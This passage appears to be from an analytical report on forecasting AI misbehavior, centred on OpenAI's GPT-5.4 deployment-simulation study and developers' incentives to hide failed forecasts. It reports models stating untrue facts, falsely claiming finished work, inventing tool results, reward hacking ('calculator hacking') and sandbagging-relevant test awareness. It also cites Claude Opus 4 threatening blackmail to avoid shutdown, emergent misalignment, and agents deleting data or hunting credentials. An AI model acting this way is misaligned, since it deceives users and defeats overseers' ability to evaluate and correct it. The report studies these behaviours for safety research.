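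Experts also disagree about how test scores relate to real effects. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. METR ran it with the Forecasting Research Institute because people drew very different conclusions from the same measurements of AI's research ability. Such a group could usefully answer a conditional question: if a model scores above the best human team on a test, how much will it raise novices' success rate in a trial that starts within three months? The short delay matters because the models in the Active Site trial were already old when its results came out.

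## How forecasts of misbehavior have turned out

Scoring a forecast of misbehavior requires counting what the model does after release. A team at OpenAI predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, registered the predictions, and later compared them with real ChatGPT conversations.

### How deployment simulation works

The team made its predictions by deployment simulation, which means having an unreleased model answer the openings of past real conversations. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

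1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the grader (another language model), and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
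5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

For GPT-5.4, the openings came from about 200,000 user conversations with GPT-5.2 between December 11, 2025, and January 31, 2026. The real rates came from about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 between March 12 and 26, 2026. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, judged only the last reply in each conversation. For deception and similar behavior, it also read the model's private reasoning.

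Hand-written tests contain whatever requests the test writers thought of. In a deployment simulation, requests appear about as often as they do in real use, so the share of bad replies directly estimates the real rate. The method covers only one reply at a time, so it can't show how a user and a model influence each other over the rest of a conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

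### The 20 predictions

The first 11 behaviors in the table are types of content that OpenAI's policies prohibit. The other nine are mostly forms of deception or of avoiding work. All figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
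| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
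| Stating facts that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
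| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The team registered three hypotheses. The first was that the simulation would predict these rates better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. The second was that the simulation would also predict them better than OpenAI's older tests, which exist for nine of the content categories. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about one reply in 35,000, and the audit after release found none.

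The older tests, called Challenging Prompts, consist of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Models fail these tests far more often than they fail in ordinary use. On the sexual-content test, for example, 6.7% of GPT-5.4's replies were unsafe, compared with 0.11% in real conversations. Williams and colleagues turned test results into forecasts by fitting the equation log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β* for each category, where *x* is the failure rate on the test and *q* is the real rate. They had data from only three earlier models, which is very little for estimating both *α* and *β*.

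Some of the resulting forecasts were far off. None of the three earlier models had failed the extremism test, and the equation gave a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 4.6. For non-violent wrongdoing, it gave 0.7 when the actual rate was 11.4. The older tests are therefore a weak baseline for predicting rates, although OpenAI designed them to see how models handle difficult cases.

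### Three versions of the result

The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, which Williams and colleagues say was before the release. But they also say the measurement window opened seven days after release, and the sampled conversations start on March 12, which would put the release on March 5. Time zones may explain the mismatch. It matters little in practice, because nobody could have had data from the measurement window on March 6.

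After the release, the team made its simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. It left the categories, hypotheses, measurement window, scoring rule and statistical tests unchanged. The conversations in the measurement window had already taken place by then. The team states that none of its members looked at the outcomes until April 21, but readers have to take its word for this.

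The researchers found two mistakes after they had seen the outcomes. A programming error had made the forecasts from the older tests worse than they should have been. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of stating untrue facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better by comparison, and the team corrected them.

The table shows the difference in average penalty under the registered likelihood score, in nats per 100,000 replies. Negative numbers favor the simulation.

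| Version | Against GPT-5.2's rates | p-value | Against the older tests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 forecasts | +4.8 | 0.64 | −5.8 | 0.13 |
| April 20 forecasts, outcomes unseen | −7.8 | 0.20 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | +3.2 | 0.66 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

The copying mistake explains the whole change in the first comparison between April and the final version. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 322.3, so assuming no change looked much worse starting from 74 than from 267.7. Under the likelihood score, that one number moves the average over all 20 categories by about 11 nats, the difference between −7.8 and +3.2.

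None of the three versions supports the first hypothesis. The p-value never came close to the usual 0.05 threshold, and in the final version the simulation did slightly worse than assuming no change. These results don't prove that the simulation adds nothing, because a few common behaviors dominated the average and the test covered only one model. If the likelihood score had left out untrue facts, the simulation would have done better than assuming no change.

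The second hypothesis has some support, but the initial p-value of 0.006 came from a comparison with a faulty baseline. The corrected value is 0.047, barely below the 0.05 threshold, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. A common adjustment for testing two hypotheses would also lower the threshold to 0.025, which the corrected value would not meet.

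The older tests were also easy to beat. Over the same nine categories, assuming that rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's would have achieved about 95% of the simulation's advantage over the older tests. The results are therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI's older tests predict rates poorly than that its simulation predicts them well.

Registration didn't prevent either mistake, but it left the earlier numbers on record, so readers can see how much each correction changed the result. Both corrections weakened the case for the team's own method, which makes it less likely that the researchers were looking for changes that would favor it.

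### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases it studied. The 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation did about as well as assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rates. Both had a median error of about 1.5-fold, and the correlations were about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. A high correlation is easy to get because some behaviors are always much more common than others. For example, models state untrue facts far more often than they produce extremist propaganda, and this pattern is already visible in the previous model's rates.

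The simulation did best at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. The team compared simulated rates for the new and old models so that some of the errors common to both would cancel out. Over three releases, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the real rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the older tests got it right in 7.

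Only four of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4. The simulation was right in all four and the older tests in two. The team analyzed the other nine cases after the models had been released. Three of the older tests' six errors were ties rather than wrong answers, because no model failed the extremism test, so it predicted no change each time. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the older tests in seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

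When the real change was smaller than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the older tests in 9. Neither result is clearly better than guessing. Small changes are hard to predict and may partly be noise, so getting them wrong does a developer little harm.

Williams and colleagues also report that the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold. It was less accurate in six of the nine categories where the rate changed less. The first comparison favors the simulation because it includes only categories where assuming no change was certain to be wrong by at least 1.5-fold, and a developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be.

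In eight categories, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5-fold, and it was closer to the outcome than GPT-5.2's rate in only four of them. For example, it correctly predicted the threefold rise in misreported tool results, but it also predicted that untrue statements would halve, and they became more common. A developer knows which changes the forecast predicts, but acting on every large one would have misled it about half the time. Comparing two simulated rates, as the team did for directions of change, should work better than comparing a simulated rate with a real one.

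### The 21-fold error

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns a shortcut that earns reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. The behavior first appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The team predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, which would have meant the problem was almost solved, but it rose to 35.2.

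The team separated the effect of changes in users' requests from that of an unrealistic simulation. The changes in requests accounted for at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least eight here.

Williams and colleagues generated the simulated replies with different software from the system that serves real users. They suspect this was the main problem, and have since fixed it. Calculator hacking depends on how a model uses its browser, so a difference in the surrounding software would plausibly affect it more than a behavior such as graphic violence.

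OpenAI considers this good news because fixing software is easier than predicting what users will do. A developer can also look for such errors before release by simulating the model already in use and comparing the results with its real conversations. This check can find a fault in the simulation, but it may miss one that affects only the new model.

The team could probably also have reduced the error caused by changes in requests. It took its openings from a long period that ended about six weeks before the measurement window. Its later analysis suggested that more recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

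### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The team had three newer models each answer 100,000 of these chats. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

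Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it, the forecasts' average error for misaligned behavior rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance. An outside group could therefore register rough forecasts before a release, but scoring them would require the developer to publish the real rates, measured with the same grader.

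### Models that recognize tests

If a model behaves better because it recognizes a test, a forecast based on that test will underestimate misbehavior. Deployment simulation should reduce this problem because its conversations begin with messages from real users.

The team had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify complete conversations as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as questions written like an exam or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled seem to have involved homework or users trying out the model.

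A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about this while working, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, close to the simulated rate, and in 0.84% to 76% of traditional tests, with the highest rates in tests for deception and cheating. Explicit reasoning that someone was testing the model's alignment appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in up to 26.8% of alignment tests.

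These results are encouraging for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat, but newer models working as agents may recognize tests more often. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra doing OpenAI employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases. The figure was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same simulated tasks and 0.76% in the original, real work, which several models had done. OpenAI can't tell how much of the increase comes from an unrealistic simulation and how much from Astra being more likely to suspect a test in general.

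OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed such awareness and compared the two again. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol, so open suspicion doesn't explain its better conduct, though suspicion that Astra never wrote down could still explain some of it.

Astra expressed awareness of being tested even more often in Apollo Research's tests, in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

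### Simulating agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on things outside the conversation. A single task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, servers and websites. Nobody can restore all of these to their state at the time of the original conversation. If developers instead connected an unreleased agent to live systems, it could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

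OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator writes the result. It can draw on the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. The original conversation also lets it reproduce temporary faults, such as a lost connection. OpenAI considers this important because tool failures often provoke misbehavior.

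To measure realism, OpenAI showed another model, the judge, real and simulated versions of the same task and asked which was real. The simulated version passed as real 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, where a perfect simulation would score 50%. The team had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the judge's instructions, so the score may be partly specific to that judge. The agent may also detect a simulation that the judge misses, because it can run further commands to check its surroundings.

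Later versions scored slightly lower, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. OpenAI used Sol as the judge for both, while the judge for the 49.5% result was based on GPT-5.4, so the drop may be due to a better judge.

A more basic limit is that the simulation takes a single employee's coding task and has the agent complete only the last turn. It therefore cannot reproduce hundreds of agents finding one another during a cybersecurity evaluation, as happened before the July break-in at Hugging Face.

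### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI kept publishing forecasts after GPT-5.4. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 23, 2026) gives estimates for prohibited content and deception in ChatGPT. It estimates that about 56 in every 100,000 of the model's replies would be flagged as harassment before OpenAI's other safeguards took effect. The company called the method experimental and warned that its biases are sometimes significant. For instance, it predicted that GPT-5.5 would make more untrue statements than GPT-5.4, but thought that removing personal details from the conversations might have caused false alarms.

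Nobody has fairly scored those estimates. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on July 9, 2026, that it had changed its simulation so much that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the April estimates. It promised to prioritize such checks in future system cards. OpenAI kept this explanation when it updated the card in August.

The July card forecasts 8.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the April estimate for GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it found no statistically significant difference in harassment. Most of the apparent improvement therefore seems to come from a change in measurement. Someone who had registered a prediction that harassment would fall by half could have claimed success by comparing the two cards.

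OpenAI could have avoided this problem by keeping the old grader and simulation and running them once more after GPT-5.5's release. A developer can improve its method and still score its earlier forecasts if it sets aside the resources to run the old and new versions side by side.

OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much prohibited content overall as GPT-5.5. It expected sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health to fall by roughly 40%. It also expected concealed uncertainty to fall by 10% and false claims of finished work to fall by about 30%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it didn't adjust for testing many categories. With 20 categories and no real changes, about two would count as significant by chance.

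The July card also reports that the simulation produced no calculator hacking. This result is less reassuring because the 21-fold underestimate a few months earlier was of the same behavior. OpenAI had improved its method in the meantime, but only Sol's real rate of calculator hacking can show whether the improvement was enough.

The card reports median errors of 1.2-fold for prohibited content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior. OpenAI obtained these figures by simulating GPT-5.5 on openings from GPT-5.5's own conversations and comparing the results with what the model had really done. They therefore measure how realistic the simulation is, not how well it predicts a new model's behavior with new requests.

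Of its forecasts, OpenAI came closest to checking the one for agents. The simulation suggested that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. The company reports that it saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of Sol. This is some evidence that the simulation works, but it isn't a scored forecast, because OpenAI gives no figure for the real increase and no rule for what would have counted as a failure. Some of the openings also came from employees' work with a nearly finished version of Sol, so OpenAI already had experience of the model's behavior.

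Agents in an evaluation that included Sol set up their new message board one day before OpenAI published the card. The card's statement that serious misbehavior remained rare was about employees' coding work, and it may well have been true there.

OpenAI forecast that GPT-6 Astra would receive 53% fewer serious flags than Sol in employees' coding work, based on 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Flags for less serious misbehavior fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. In the section of the system card that presents this forecast, OpenAI doesn't score the one it made for Sol two months earlier.

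If employees give Astra harder or riskier tasks than they gave Sol, its real flag rate could rise even if it behaves better on any given task. OpenAI could account for this when scoring the Astra forecast by rerunning Sol on the tasks that employees later give Astra.

### Behavior too rare to appear in a sample

The method's limit of about one case in 200,000 messages matches the size of the samples OpenAI took from earlier models. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average and none about 37% of the time.

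For future work, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the conversations where failures are most likely, then correcting the estimate for that selection. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, and 90% of cases occur in the 0.1% of conversations that mention a certain type of software. The rate among those conversations is about one in 11,000, so a sample of 100,000 of them should contain about nine cases. Multiplying the observed rate by 0.001 gives those conversations' contribution to the overall rate. The method misses the other 10% of cases, and it requires knowing which conversations are risky, which a threat model is supposed to identify.

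*Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, by Jones, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025), treats each request as having some probability, however small, of producing a bad behavior, because the same request can produce different replies. If the behavior is writing a specific piece of text, researchers can calculate this probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word fragment, without waiting for the text to appear. In other cases, they can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same request.

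They then use only the requests with the highest probabilities to estimate how the highest probability changes as the number of requests grows. They convert each request's probability *p* to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line once the score is high enough. They fit that line to the riskiest requests in a small test and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

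An example shows how quickly the worst case can grow. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest has a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a chemical weapon, and the tenth riskiest has a one-in-a-billion chance. One request in 1,000 therefore reaches 10⁻⁶, and one in 100 reaches 10⁻⁹. The exponent shrank by a third, from 9 to 6, when the group became ten times as large. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by a third each time:

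| Requests | Probability for the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | about 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | about 1.7% |

The testers would probably not have seen any bad replies to their 1,000 requests, but they could predict that a million requests would include at least one that produces the instructions about once in every 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as in the test, for behavior that included attempts to gain power and help with dangerous chemistry. They checked the forecasts against larger sets of test requests rather than a released product. The calculation assumes that later requests resemble those in the test, so a new kind of user or a determined attacker could make the forecast much too low. It also requires someone to name the behavior in advance.

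### What researchers expected before "emergent misalignment"

The GPT-5.4 study scored a simulation and included no forecasts of the same rates from red-teamers, so it doesn't show how well the people who test models can predict misbehavior. A 2025 survey is more relevant to human expectations, although it was about an experiment rather than a released model.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions about unrelated subjects, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as arguing that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. A model trained on the same code didn't become broadly misaligned when the users in the examples had asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason,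 such as a computer-security class.

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The list included both the real results and others that hadn't happened. The respondents found the real ones highly surprising, especially the model's hostility to humans and its praise of Nazis.

Mixing real and invented results in the list guarded against hindsight, but the list also made the task easier than writing a threat model, because respondents only had to recognize a possible result as plausible rather than think of it themselves. If a result surprised them even when they saw it written down, few of them would probably have included it in their own threat models.

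But ratings of surprise can't be scored like probabilities. A researcher who rates a result as highly surprising might mean that it had a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance, and those forecasts would deserve very different scores. The respondents also rated results from a study whose authors wrote it up partly because the findings were unexpected. Surveying researchers only about striking discoveries will make them look worse at prediction than they are. A fairer test would ask for probabilities before every experiment in a research program, including those that turn out as expected.

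## Why developers have reasons to hide their misses, and what could change that

A developer that publishes a failed prediction bears the downsides, while much of the benefit goes to regulators, users and rival companies. It faces at least five pressures to keep quiet. Some are documented for AI companies, and others are only inferred from how law and markets work. None of the evidence below shows a company hiding a failed prediction.

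### Embarrassment, regulators and lawsuits

A company that reports ten misses looks worse than a rival that never recorded a prediction, even if the rival would have missed twenty. The closest documented case is a test result Anthropic published in 2025. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how researchers gave AI models a fictional user's emails, which revealed his affair and his plan to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The result made headlines and came up in Congress, but most coverage didn't emphasize that the researchers had repeatedly tried to provoke blackmail. David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI czar, dismissed the study as an easy way to generate headlines.

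After Anthropic was candid about the blackmail case, Sacks accused it of exaggerating a danger. A company that published a failed forecast would more likely be accused of not understanding its own model. Developers could plausibly fear that criticism, but the blackmail case isn't evidence that they do.

The fear of stricter regulation is also inferred. Chan suggests that a regulator could demand more tests from developers who predict badly, or block their releases, but the licensing regime he describes is hypothetical. He leaves open whether penalties would make developers invest more in understanding their models. They might stop predicting instead. If a regulator can identify poor predictors only among companies that volunteer predictions, a company can avoid the risk of penalties by not volunteering any.

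Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A written forecast could help plaintiffs prove what a company knew.

A recorded prediction could also help plaintiffs prove negligence. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a company is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than P × L, where P is the probability of the harm and L is the loss. Suppose a developer's staff had recorded a 2% chance of a cyberattack costing $1 billion, and the company had rejected a $5 million safeguard that would have prevented it. The expected loss was $20 million, four times the cost of the safeguard. Plaintiffs normally have to argue about P, but here they could take the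 2% from the company's own files.

In this example, the forecast could hurt the company in court because it put the chance of harm high enough to justify buying the safeguard. If the staff had put the chance at 0.1%, the expected loss would have been only $1 million, and the company could argue that it honestly thought the safeguard wasn't worth buying. Fear of lawsuits is therefore more a reason to avoid recording predictions of harm than a reason to hide the wrong ones. But having no record isn't a complete defense, because a court can still ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen. A company that predicted a harm and paid for the safeguard also has good evidence that it was careful.

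### Forecasts around a stock-market listing

US securities law protects companies from some investor lawsuits over predictions that turn out wrong. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company is protected if it identifies a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make the outcome differ. It is also protected if investors can't prove that the people responsible knew the statement was false.

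A developer preparing its first listing falls outside this protection for two reasons. The protection does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. It also covers only companies that already have to file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which most private companies don't have to do.

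Going public doesn't fully solve the problem. The statute's definition of a forward-looking statement covers financial projections, management's plans for its products, and the assumptions behind them. A forecast that a model will harass users in 36 of every 100,000 replies doesn't clearly fit any of these. The protection also applies only to private lawsuits under securities law, so it wouldn't cover a suit by a user the model had harmed.

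Companies have another defense in an IPO. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable, explains that courts may excuse a failed prediction if the company gave enough warnings and didn't intend to deceive investors. Private companies can use this defense too, but the exact standard varies between federal circuits.

The law professor Amanda Rose argued in a letter to the SEC that excluding IPOs from the statutory protection prevents nearly all public disclosure of management's projections around the offerings. She was writing about business projections, so applying her argument to forecasts of model behavior is an inference. Separate "gun-jumping" rules restrict what companies can communicate while going public. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in May 2026 that he would welcome changes to those rules, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’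 Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026).

Anthropic kept disclosing the dangers of AI while it went public under these rules. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, called an S-1. It filed the public version on October 26 and began trading in November. On September 12, between the two filings, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors fill 93 of the public filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX.

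The risk factors describe what might happen but contain little that can be scored. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a warning that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also says it can't guarantee it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. Both warnings are candid, but neither includes a probability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the company played down the danger.

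Securities law gives companies a reason to keep public warnings vague, because general warnings help protect them and a number gives investors something to compare with the outcome. A number recorded in private can also make a vague public warning riskier. If staff had put the chance of a serious incident at 60%, investors could later argue that a warning that one "may" occur had misled them. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, to proceed, partly because Alphabet had allegedly described a risk as hypothetical after it had occurred. A cautious lawyer might advise staff not to record such estimates, although there is no evidence that any AI developer's lawyers have done so.

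### Trade secrecy

Explaining why a forecast failed may reveal how the developer trained the model, and publishing the list of questions may reveal which abilities the developer is working on. Developers measure rates of misbehavior using private conversations, and OpenAI acknowledges that this leaves outside auditors with less access to realistic data than developers have.

Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to hide the scores themselves. OpenAI published forecast and actual rates for 20 behaviors without releasing the conversations or describing how it trained GPT-5.4. Competitors could learn that the model sometimes used its browser as a calculator, but not how to build a better model. A developer might still call an embarrassing miss a trade secret, and outsiders would have trouble checking the claim.

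### Publishing only the hits

Suppose a developer records 20 yes-or-no predictions and is no better at them than a coin flip. About ten will be right. If it publishes only those, its record will appear to be ten out of ten. A reader who thinks these were the only predictions will calculate a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing that well by luck. The actual chance of getting at least ten of 20 predictions right by luck is 59%.

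Asking for probabilities doesn't prevent this. If the developer stated 90% confidence in every answer and half were wrong, its average Brier score over all 20 would be 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% each time. But the ten correct predictions it published would average 0.01.

Developers can also choose which forecasting exercises to publish. A company that forecasts the behavior of eight models, with a 50% chance of beating the baseline each time, has a 99.6% chance of beating it at least once.

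Readers can guard against selective reporting if they know how many predictions the developer recorded. They can count the ten missing results as misses and conclude that the developer was right at least half the time. This is harsh on a company with a good reason to withhold results, but an auditor could confirm them without releasing the details.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have an argument that this problem should solve itself. Suppose the quality of each developer's predictions is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and outsiders judge silent developers by the average quality of the silent group. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume 50. Every developer above 50 then gains by publishing, which lowers the silent group's average to 25. Developers above 25 now gain by publishing too, and this continues until only the worst have nothing to gain. Sanford Grossman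 and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

The argument assumes that outsiders know every developer has a score to publish. In 1985, Ronald Dye showed what happens when they don't. A developer with a bad score can then hide among those that never scored anything. If a share *q* of developers have scored their predictions, those below a cutoff *t* stay silent, where

*t* = [50(1 − *q*) + *qt*²/200] / [(1 − *q*) + *qt*/100].

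The right-hand side is the average quality of the silent group. Developers without a score average 50, and those hiding one average *t*/2.

| Share of developers with a score | Developers with a score stay silent below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 49 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 100% | 0 |

AI developers seem to be near the top of this table, because few are known to score their predictions. Almost half of the developers that did score theirs could safely hide the result. In the model, requiring every developer to score its predictions would also lead developers to publish many more results, even if publishing stayed voluntary.

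Publishing a score also has to do the developer little harm. If the resulting lawsuits and bad headlines hurt a developer as much as losing *c* points would, then even when everyone has a score, those below 2*c* won't publish. If the harm equals ten points, the bottom fifth won't publish.

Finally, people have to infer that withheld information is probably bad, and often they don't. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), a laboratory experiment in which one player could reveal or withhold a number and another had to guess it. Players tended to withhold low numbers, but the guessers weren't suspicious enough, so they guessed too high on average. People choosing a chatbot probably think even less about predictions that its developer never published.

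### Easy, vague and exaggerated predictions

A developer that publishes everything can still improve its score by choosing easy questions. Suppose its average Brier score is 0.36 on two hard questions, worse than the baseline's 0.25. It then adds 18 questions whose answers are nearly certain, such as whether the new model will beat its predecessor on at least one benchmark, and gives the correct answer a 99% chance each time. Its average Brier score falls to 0.036, but its skill score stays at about −0.44 because the baseline also does well on the easy questions.

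Vague predictions are harder to detect by calculation. Anthropic's warning about capabilities discovered after release will look correct if such a capability turns up, but it won't look wrong if none does. That is normal in a list of risks for investors, but it would be a problem if the company later counted the warning as a successful prediction.

Developers can benefit from exaggerating danger even when regulators don't penalize underestimates. A company that predicts a severe danger can credit its safeguards when little happens, and investors can take the prediction as a sign that its models are powerful. A regulator could check for this by looking for developers whose forecasts of danger are consistently too high.

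Developers can also influence the outcome of a test. A developer that predicted a low hacking score could give the model poor tools and too little time. The opinion piece *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, by Chowdhury and Kumar, describes similar tricks on public benchmarks, including cherry-picking results and fitting prompts to a particular test. Developers therefore shouldn't be the only ones choosing the questions or running the tests.

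### The miss that OpenAI published

Developers sometimes publish their misses despite these incentives. OpenAI registered the hypothesis that its simulation would predict GPT-5.4's misbehavior better than assuming no change would, and it published the results even though they didn't support the hypothesis. Its researchers also published corrections that made their method look worse.

But readers have to go to the research paper to learn that a registered hypothesis failed. In its shorter public summary, OpenAI reports that the simulation did better than the company's older tests. It compares the simulation with the assumption of no change only for behaviors whose real rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and the simulation did better on those. OpenAI says it chose those behaviors because large changes matter most for assessing risk. The summary discloses that some errors were much larger than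 the median, but it omits the registered comparison over all 20 behaviors.

The failure was also easy to admit, because it concerned a new research method and the researchers could reasonably expect credit for honesty. The case shows that a developer will publish a miss of this kind, but publishing a failed prediction that a model was safe to release would be much harder.

### Dated warnings and their outcomes

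OpenAI and Anthropic have also warned that upcoming models might cross their danger thresholds. These warnings put the companies' expectations on record, but they are not easy to score.

In February 2025, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was a substantial probability that its next model would require ASL-3 safeguards. These are the stricter protections that Anthropic's policy required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, and applied ASL-3 safeguards only to Opus 4. It called this a precaution, because it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 had definitely crossed the threshold.

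OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level of biological capability. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that level as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both warnings were useful because they gave the public and the companies' own staff notice of a change that came within three months. They came true as predictions that the companies would apply stricter safeguards, but were not confirmed as predictions that a model would have the dangerous ability, because neither company had established that it did. Anthropic's warning has a further ambiguity because only one of its next two models received the safeguards.

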